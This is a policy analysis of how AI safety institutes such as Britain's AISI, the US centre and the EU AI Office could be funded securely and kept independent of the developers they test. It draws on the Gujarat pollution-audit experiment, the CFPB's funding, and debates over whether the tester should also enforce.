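A pooled fund collects from all developers and pays evaluators whom the developers do not choose. If the fund is voluntary, its contributors can end it. Kalkar and colleagues cite the International Accord, an agreement on garment factory safety, as an example. Only clothing brands that sign it pay into it, on a sliding scale. Governments can also contribute to such funds. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and its sponsors do not judge its research projects.

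A tested company has the most control over its evaluator when it pays the evaluator directly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who relied on those ratings lost heavily when the housing market fell.

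*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies as evidence that payment affected the ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. They found a wider gap between the ratings where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

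A company can give up some of this control by paying in advance. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million for six years. Meta can't withdraw that money to punish an unwelcome decision, but the Board needs further contributions from Meta to carry on.

AI developers already choose which private evaluators to hire and pay them directly. A public institute paid on the same terms would lose much of its value, even to the developer, because customers would have little reason to trust a favourable finding from an evaluator the developer could replace.

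### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on replacing direct payment comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its most polluting plants had been required to submit yearly audits since 1996, and the plants in the experiment had hired and paid private firms to do them. The rules looked strict on paper. The regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

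Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the work and a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a full audit usually cost.
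- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks on a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

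The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from picking more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

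Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. So was the rise in the share of readings within the legal limits, which was less than three percentage points. The worst polluters made the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for them, so they had the most to fear from an accurate report.

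Because each plant in the treatment group got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or accuracy pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked, and an auditor facing checks would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for it, but that comparison is between two years rather than between randomly chosen groups.

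Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

The experiment supports having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. It is weaker evidence for levies, because the researchers raised the money for the pool and the plants in the treatment group paid nothing towards it. The experiment therefore did not test whether large contributors would gain influence over the system. The regulator could also close plants down. A voluntary AI institute without that power might report just as accurately but change developers' behaviour less.

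### A voluntary fund tied to AI spending

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled fund that AI companies would set up themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year. Contributions would grow automatically with the industry, and philanthropists could add to the fund.

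An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide which assessors were eligible and which methods they could use, then select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, and could report attempts at interference through a protected channel. The proposal cites Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

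The fund would prevent a company from dismissing an assessor after a bad report, but the company could still stop contributing. The formula relies on capital spending, which is a poor measure of who develops AI. A developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending, so the formula might charge the data centre's owner instead of the company that built the model. Companies would also have some freedom to decide which spending counted as AI. A levy on computing used for training, whether owned or rented, would track AI development more closely, though someone would have to verify the figures.

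### A compulsory fund with an administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators approved by a public authority. Some US states have begun to arrange such approval. A law would require AI companies to pay in advance and allow enforcement against those that did not. The charge would depend on the expected work, including how complex the assessment was and how much a model had changed, with a sliding scale based on company size.

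A fund administrator within the body that approves evaluators would collect the money. It would be governed separately from that body, with no role for the companies or the evaluators. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and independent auditors would publish a yearly report on its accounts.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. The main one would pay for evaluations. A protected reserve would cover repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. Of the other three, one would pay for better methods and new evaluators, one for public reporting, and one for administration.

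Evaluators would submit a test plan to win an assignment. An allocation committee would check their competence and security before comparing their prices. The company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of the work. An evaluator could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

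The model is based partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. Public companies and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities) fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, and a company that fails to pay can face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, oversees the PCAOB's budget.

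The comparison is useful for how to collect the money, but it has two limits. First, the PCAOB oversees audit firms but gets most of its fees from the companies those firms audit, whereas the AI proposal would charge the companies being tested. Second, American companies still hire and pay their own auditors, and the PCAOB checks the auditors' work. Kalkar and colleagues would take the hiring away from companies as well, which goes well beyond the American audit system and is closer to the Gujarat experiment.

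### Whether large payers still have weight

A levy or pooled fund stops a company from paying for a particular result, but a company that supplies much of the total may still influence the budget. This objection is serious in AI because there are so few developers. Suppose six companies contribute 50, 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10, for a total of 150. Each of the two largest supplies a third of the money.

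Either of the two largest companies would be free to leave Koivula and Tlaie's fund, which would then lose a third of its income. The administrator would know this when choosing who should test that company's next model. Contributions might also rise and fall with the companies' investment plans, even if the amount of testing needed stayed the same.

The compulsory fund deals with the threat to leave, because a company that stopped paying would be breaking the law. A large payer could still tell legislators that the fund is wasteful or its fees too high. Stigler's point about small groups applies, since six companies can organise against a charge much more easily than the thousands that pay for the PCAOB. The proposal's reserve would help the fund survive a dispute, but the public body that approves the fees would be an obvious target for lobbying.

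Setting the budget first and then dividing it among the companies protects the institute's income if one company leaves the market, because the others pay more. With a fixed rate, such as 0.05% of spending, the institute would lose that company's payment. The drawback of setting the budget first is that all the companies then benefit from keeping it small.

A government could also cap each company's payment and cover the difference from taxes. With a cap of 30 in the example, the six companies would pay 110 and taxpayers 40. No company would supply more than a fifth of the budget, and taxpayers would pay much less than under full tax funding.

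### What carries over to a public institute

Both proposals are for private evaluators that compete for work. With a public institute, there is no need for an administrator to assign the evaluator, because developers can't choose among several national institutes in the same country. They can still favour private evaluators over the institute, or cooperate more readily with an institute abroad.

The same separation between payer and tester would be easy to set up for AI evaluators. A tax authority or other public body could collect a levy and pay it into a dedicated account, while the legislature set the institute's budget. The institute's staff would not bill the companies they test and would not need to know how much each one paid. Its managers could also rotate staff between developers so that no team comes to depend on its relationship with one company.

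Back-checks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks. For an AI model, a second team would need the same version, with the same safeguards removed, and enough time to repeat the work. An access agreement would have to provide for this, because the developer could otherwise refuse the second visit. Two teams using the same flawed method might get the same wrong result, so some repeat tests should use different methods.

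An institute without legal powers should not be paid by stages. Kalkar and colleagues pair payment by stages with a duty on companies to provide information and an arbitrator who can settle disputes about access. If AISI were paid only as it completed each stage of a test, a developer could delay the institute's income by delaying access. Such an institute should have its money before negotiations begin, whether from taxpayers or a levy.

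## How secure the money should be, and against whom

An institute that has its money before negotiations begin can still lose it later. Developers may lobby for a smaller budget after an unwelcome report. The government may also cut the budget because its priorities have changed or a finding embarrasses ministers. Protecting the institute from one of these threats can expose it more to the other. Tax funding leaves it dependent on politicians. Relying on companies for money or computing power reduces that dependence but gives the companies influence over the institute.

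An institute worried that ministers will cut its budget may also seek support from the companies it tests. The trade association techUK asked for more AISI funding before the British Budget of autumn 2026 (*Budget Bytes*, 2026), and OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give CAISSI more money (AP, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Companies evidently don't want these bodies to be short of money at present. But an institute that needs their support to keep its budget has a reason not to offend them.

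Gifts in kind create a similar dependence. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits (free use of AI models) from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it has less of a conflict of interest than a body that tests its donors' models. Credits are a poor substitute for cash when funding an evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) considers evaluators to control their resources only if the provider cannot withdraw those resources at will during the funded period. By its assessment, philanthropic grants meet this test, but company credits only partly do.

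### What the three bodies have

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest published budget of the three. In its research plans, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allotted it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. This is a 9% cut in cash terms, though DSIT expected the lower amount to "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26. AISI has continued to advertise £66 million a year and "long-term resourcing commitments" on its website.

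In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, on top of the £240 million planned for 2026/27 to 2029/30. HM Treasury's announcement gave no period for the £120 million, though it specified three years for extra money for another body, the AI Economics Institute. If AISI spends the full £360 million by March 2030, its budget will average £90 million a year.

The American centre has much less. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP put this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, Roll Call (2026) reported. Congress would still have to vote separately to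 provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year.

AP described the centre as tiny and reported that it had lost staff. Its director, Chris Fall, also resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, replaced him as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

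The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. That number covers policy, innovation and enforcement as well as testing, so it isn't comparable with AISI's technical staff of more than 100. The Commission also invited bids in 2025 for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help the office assess risks from general-purpose models, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The office's money comes from the EU's seven-year budget, which runs to the end of 2027.

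### Changing the mandate without cutting the budget

A government can change an institute's work without threatening its money. When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they also narrowed its work to risks with security implications. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The department had included bias in its 2023 list of risks. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping one subject and adding another.

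Elected ministers are entitled to set priorities, and a small institute may do better work on fewer subjects, so the 2025 name change is weak evidence of improper pressure. It does show that ministers can still choose an institute's subjects when its budget is steady, unless the law prevents them.

The American centre has been through larger changes on an unchanged budget. It too was renamed in June 2025, and Congress then attached instructions to the 2026 funding, directing NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination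 problems with the Commerce Department. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer published its reports, according to AP.

A funding guarantee should therefore come with a mandate in law and a right to publish without a minister's approval. Greater organisational distance from government would also help. In 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* described AISI as separating from government to become an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. AISI still describes itself as part of DSIT.

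An institute with a secure budget and a clear mandate may still lack models to test. Business Standard cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had not given AISI the latest version of its Mythos model.

### Five ways to secure a budget

| Instrument | What it protects against | Who can still weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote | Cuts by ministers acting alone, if the law limits them | The legislature, every year |
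| Multi-year settlement | Routine yearly bargaining | Ministers who move money between programmes, or a new government |
| Statutory formula | Annual cuts and, if payment is automatic, ministers' refusal to pay | The legislature, by changing the law |
| Reserve | A short gap in funding | Ministers who treat the savings as a reason to pay less |
| Endowment or trust | Withdrawal of money already paid in | Trustees, and anyone whose further contributions it needs |

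Annual votes do the most damage by creating uncertainty. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's science budget by 47%, and Congress refused. *President Trump aimed to cut science funding* (Riddle, 2026) reports that one NASA astrophysicist still spent a year not knowing whether he would keep his job, and that many of his colleagues left. They did not come back when the money was restored. A team of AI testers would probably lose people faster, since its members could easily find better-paid work.

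An annual vote can also protect an agency from the executive. The same 2026 funding deal barred agencies from cutting more than 5% of a programme's staff or money without congressional approval. That protection expires with the spending law, and Congress often passes the next one late. In November 2026 the US government was running on a stopgap funding law due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

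A multi-year settlement makes it easier to hire and plan. According to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), the British plan for 2026 to 2030 was the first multi-year research budget since 2022. But DSIT called its figures "a guide" and kept the power to move money away from work that was not delivering the expected results. So AISI has some protection from annual budget negotiations, but little from a minister who has lost confidence in it.

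A reserve can fund an institute through a late budget or a short political dispute. A reserve covering one year of AISI's planned budget would be about £60 million. An endowment large enough to replace that annual budget would need £1.5 billion if it paid out 4% a year. A government could instead put five years' funding, about £300 million, into a trust, but like Meta's Oversight Board, the institute would eventually need more. Neither an endowment nor a trust adjusts easily if testing becomes much more expensive.

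### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law, is a useful test of funding an agency by statutory formula. Congress created it in 2010 and funded it outside the annual budget process. Its director asks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for the amount the bureau reasonably needs, up to a legal cap. Until 2025 that cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

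Payday lenders' trade associations challenged the arrangement, arguing that it bypassed Congress's constitutional power over spending. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge 7–2 in May 2024, in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a valid appropriation only had to identify a source of public money and what the agency could spend it on, so Congress did not have to approve the money each year.

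The ruling confirmed that the CFPB could draw the money, but it didn't stop a director from choosing not to. In 2020 the Supreme Court had ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will, so a new administration could quickly install its own. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because its balance of about $712 million was more than enough. The bureau's leadership stopped most of its work and tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, though court orders delayed the dismissals.

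Congress then cut the cap from 12% to 6.5% in July 2025. The law funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the Justice Department newly interpreted in November to mean profits. Because the Federal Reserve had been running at a loss, this reading would have left the bureau nothing to draw. A federal judge rejected it at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. The bureau had kept its legal right to funding, but under a much lower cap and after its own head had spent nearly a year trying to shrink it.

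The CFPB's funding was designed to withstand hostile legislators and the industries that lobbied them. Its weak point was that the director had to request the money, and the president controlled the director. The bureau's savings, which might have protected it in a dispute with Congress, gave Vought, the acting director, a reason to request nothing.

The designer of an AI institute could avoid several of these weaknesses:

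- The law should set a minimum payment as well as a maximum.
- The treasury should pay automatically on a fixed date, without a request from the director or a minister.
- A reserve below a stated size should not reduce the next payment.
- The formula should name a source of money that does not disappear when another public body makes a loss.

These provisions would not stop a future legislature from changing the law, as Congress did in July 2025, or make a hostile director spend the money well. The CFPB is also an imperfect comparison, because it can penalise companies and so makes enemies that a voluntary testing body may not. But an AI institute that gained enforcement powers would face more of this hostility, so its funding should be secure before it gets them.

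### What security buys

The most obvious use for secure money is hiring skilled staff. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit model testers because they can earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". Someone considering a two-year post will want higher pay, but also some confidence that the job will last that long.

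No institute can match the developers' spending. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in the year before the British announcement, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. AISI's planned £60 million (about $80 million) is less than 1% of that. The institute therefore has to offer other things, such as access to classified information or the chance to compare models from several companies, which depend on it lasting long enough to be useful.

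Evaluators also need computing power that the developer cannot switch off. AISI reports having priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that those which designed their own tests but didn't control the resources needed to run them never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and most of the projects had far fewer resources than AISI. But AISI would face a similar problem if it designed a demanding test and needed a developer's credits to run it.

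The same paper examines joint tests by ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes. Kenyan staff wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise led by Singapore and Britain, but the published records do not show that Kenya ran any models. A government that pays only for experts may get an institute that contributes to other countries' tests but can't repeat them.

Multi-year funding also lets the institute follow a developer's models from one version to the next. If a new model scores higher on a cyberattack test, the testers need to know whether the model improved or they changed the test. They can rerun the old tasks and compare methods if the same team, records and equipment are still there. If the budget lapses between releases, the institute may be left with two scores that nobody can safely compare. Funding should therefore cover several model generations, and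 a rolling commitment of three to five years is a more sensible minimum than a single year.

### Keeping a secure institute accountable

The usual objection to this much security is that an agency with a safe income may drift into work nobody needs, or test so slowly that its results are useless. Developers and taxpayers could fairly complain about either, but threatening the whole budget is a crude remedy because the threat can be used to punish the institute for unpopular findings as easily as for poor work.

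External audit is a better place to start. The UK's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office already examine public bodies' spending and performance. Auditors could check whether an institute had spent its computing budget sensibly, or kept staff idle while models were waiting to be tested. They should not decide whether a finding about a particular model was too harsh, because that would need technical expertise and could expose the institute to political pressure again.

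Legislators also need a regular account of the institute's workload. Obernolte proposed raising the American centre's authorised funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. A yearly report could give the number of models tested, the days of access for each, the requests that developers refused and the time between each test and its write-up. It could leave out classified findings and companies' secrets and still show whether a shortage of money, staff or access was holding up the work.

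A review every few years would let the legislature change the institute's duties or its level of funding. The House bill's authorisation would end after fiscal year 2032, which would give Congress a natural time for a review, but six years is a long time in AI. A review after three years, by people whom neither the developers nor the responsible minister had chosen alone, would identify a failing institute sooner. Funding should continue at its existing level until the legislature acts on the review, so that nobody could close the institute just by delaying the reviewers' report.

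## Whether the tester should also be the enforcer

Even when an institute has secure funding, somebody has to act on its findings, and in Britain that is usually the developer. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of a House of Lords debate on 16 June, records a peer's complaint that Anthropic released its Mythos and Fable models even though AISI had found ways around their safeguards before launch. The peer said that some of these weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister answered that AISI had tested both models, that the government had advised British companies about the risks, and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors.

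By the day of the debate, neither model was available anywhere, because the US government had put export controls on both. The British institute had tested them, but only the US government could block access to them.

### The case for one body

Developers find it harder to refuse a tester that can fine them. In the earlier invented example, a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 200 gave the institute another 10 units. If a separate regulator imposed the fines and acted on only half of the institute's complaints, the chance would fall to one in twenty and the institute would gain only 5 units.

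A combined body can also act on its findings more quickly, because the staff who found a fault know how they found it and can check whether a repair works. A separate enforcer has to understand their evidence, may want to repeat the test, and needs technical staff of its own. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies, so two public bodies would compete for staff with each other as well as with the developers.

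### The case for two

The usual objection is that developers will tell an enforcer less. Suppose a developer finds a weakness in its model, and the institute's help in fixing it would be worth £5 million. If the institute could also fine the developer £100 million, and the developer saw a 10% chance that disclosure would lead to that fine, the expected fine would be £10 million and the developer would keep quiet. A legal duty to disclose helps only if the institute has some chance of discovering what the developer left out. That chance is low for an engineer's private doubts or an experiment nobody wrote up.

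Aviation offers some evidence for separating the two roles. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a scheme for pilots and others to report near misses and their own mistakes. It handed the scheme to NASA the next year because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but it has only ever run alongside the FAA's inspections and penalties.

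The ROOT CAUSE Act, an American bill, applies the same idea to cyberattacks, including those that involve AI. It would create a board to investigate major incidents. The board would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

The evidence from AI testing is thinner. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued that AISI would lose its position as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator. In a January 2026 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a British minister credited close collaboration with AI companies for AISI's tests of more than 30 models and called it "the best way to proceed". These tests show that developers will often cooperate with a body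 that can't punish them, but not how they would treat one that could.

At least one developer accepts some enforcement in principle. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 pairing independent safety tests with government authority to block unsafe models. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because supporting a law in general is easier than handing over an embarrassing test result.

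Another objection to making the tester an enforcer is that officials who have approved a model have a reason to doubt later evidence that it is dangerous, because accepting the evidence means admitting a mistake. AISI avoids this problem by never declaring a model safe, an option a licensing body would not have.

### How splitting regulators can prevent collusion

If one body both tests and enforces, a company also needs to capture only that body. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, 1999) models this problem. In the model, a company has private information that the government wants, and regulators may discover parts of it. A regulator who does can report it or hide it in return for a favour from the company. Splitting the work between regulators helps only if they are corruptible, because the government must then make honesty worth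 more to them than the company's favour, and splitting can lower the cost of doing that.

The mechanism is easier to see with invented numbers:

1. A model has two serious faults. Hiding both would let the company launch on time, which is worth 100 to it. Hiding only one is worth 20, because the other fault would still delay the launch.
2. If one body knows about both faults, it can offer the company complete silence, and the company would pay up to 100 for it. The government has to make honest reporting worth at least 100 to that body, through pay, reputation or the fear of punishment.
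3. If two bodies each know about one fault, and each expects the other to report honestly, the silence of either is worth only 20 to the company. The government can keep both honest by making honesty worth 20 to each, or 40 in total.
4. The company could still try to buy both. But it would have to make two secret deals, and each would be worth little if the other failed.

The saving disappears if the two bodies agree to stay silent. It also depends on splitting the information between them, which the usual proposal for AI doesn't do. If the tester holds all the findings and the enforcer makes all the decisions, a company can prevent action by capturing either the tester, which can then withhold its findings, or the enforcer, which can ignore them.

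Splitting the roles that way could therefore make capture easier. The protection that Laffont and Martimort describe requires each body to be able to expose a problem without the other's help. For example, the tester could have the right to publish its findings, and the enforcer the power to order a test from somebody else.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, US law gave the Atomic Energy Commission two conflicting jobs, encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and regulating its safety. The commission also funded much of the safety research. In tests on a small mock-up reactor in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency cooling water failed to reach the core. The mock-up was too unlike a full-sized reactor to settle whether real emergency cooling systems would work, but the commission had already licensed reactors that relied on them. At public hearings that began in 1972,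 some of the commission's own researchers said they doubted its safety rules, and critics accused it of playing down bad news to protect the industry.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to help the industry grow. Research and the promotion of nuclear power went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

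Its habits were slower to change, since most of its staff came from the old commission. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude survived. The inquiry also thought the regulator was too absorbed in licensing plants to pay enough attention to safety as a whole.

Congress put nuclear safety testing and enforcement in the same agency. A 1974 law gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a research office so that it could check the industry's safety claims itself. Other offices in the commission license and inspect reactors.

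### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected royalties from them and enforced safety rules for their drilling. Royalties and other payments came to billions of dollars a year, and stricter safety rules could slow the drilling that generated this revenue.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. The agency engineer who had approved BP's permit for the well later testified that he had not asked for proof that the well's emergency shut-off device could cut through the drill pipe, although the rules required that proof.

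By October 2011 the department had split the agency into three. One office now collects the money, one bureau handles leasing, and another inspects rigs and punishes violations. Safety inspectors no longer work for an organisation that also has to raise revenue.

The split did not make the inspectors more skilled or more numerous. Interior still struggled to hire engineers because oil companies could pay them much more. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. An AI regulator would have the same trouble with salaries, and a reorganisation would not solve it.

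Neither case is direct evidence on whether to separate testers from enforcers. In both, the trouble came from giving a safety body a second job that depended on the industry's growth. For AI, they suggest avoiding the combination of safety work and industry promotion, rather than testing and enforcement. CAISI's mandate to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation gives it an interest in the industry's success, and the EU AI Office promotes innovation as well as enforcing rules.

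### The European Union: both powers in one institution

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the same institution can test a general-purpose model and punish the company that provides it. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Office to evaluate a model when it lacks enough information to judge whether the provider is obeying the law, or when it is investigating large-scale risks from one of the most capable models. An independent scientific panel can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert.

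The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. With each demand, it has to state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the possible fine. Before a demand is made, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own testing.

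Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently refuses access or information, or breaks the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

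The process includes some separation at the end. The provider can answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and can then ask the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges neither tested nor approved the model, to cancel or reduce the fine.

These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. By the end of November, the Commission appeared not to have announced any fine or compelled evaluation under them. Four months is a short time for a procedure with this many steps, and providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The lack of cases is therefore little evidence about whether the threat of enforcement works. The threat might already be making providers more cooperative in informal talks, which outsiders would not see.

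The Act is also weaker before a model reaches the market, which is when the British and American institutes most want access. It largely exempts research, testing and development at that stage, so the Office may still need a provider's agreement to test an unreleased model.

### Britain: proposals to give AISI powers

British ministers have preferred to leave enforcement to existing regulators. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

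The campaign group ControlAI would turn AISI itself into a regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

- a training licence for models that need more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train;
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second;
- an application licence for companies that build products on licensed models, with automatic approval if the product adds no significant capability.

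A security board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. This would give AISI the strongest position of any proposal, but AISI would later have to re-examine models it had itself licensed. Licensing data centres and applications would also take a lot of staff away from testing.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, also recommended a statutory body that could both test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. Ludlam and colleagues, writing for a law firm, objected that a single body for every sector might know too little about how, say, hospitals or lawyers use AI. That objection is weaker against a body that deals only with the most advanced models.

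In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, recommended that the tester not also be the enforcer. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend services (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

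| Proposal | Who would test | Who would enforce |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | AISI | AISI |
| Tony Blair Institute | AISI and private evaluators | Existing regulators, perhaps joined later by a new one |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A new statutory body | The same body |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | AISI and independent evaluators | A new regulator |

The government has moved some way towards legislation. On 12 October it announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

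Later that month the government went further and proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A clause like this could give AISI's requests legal force without making AISI a regulator.

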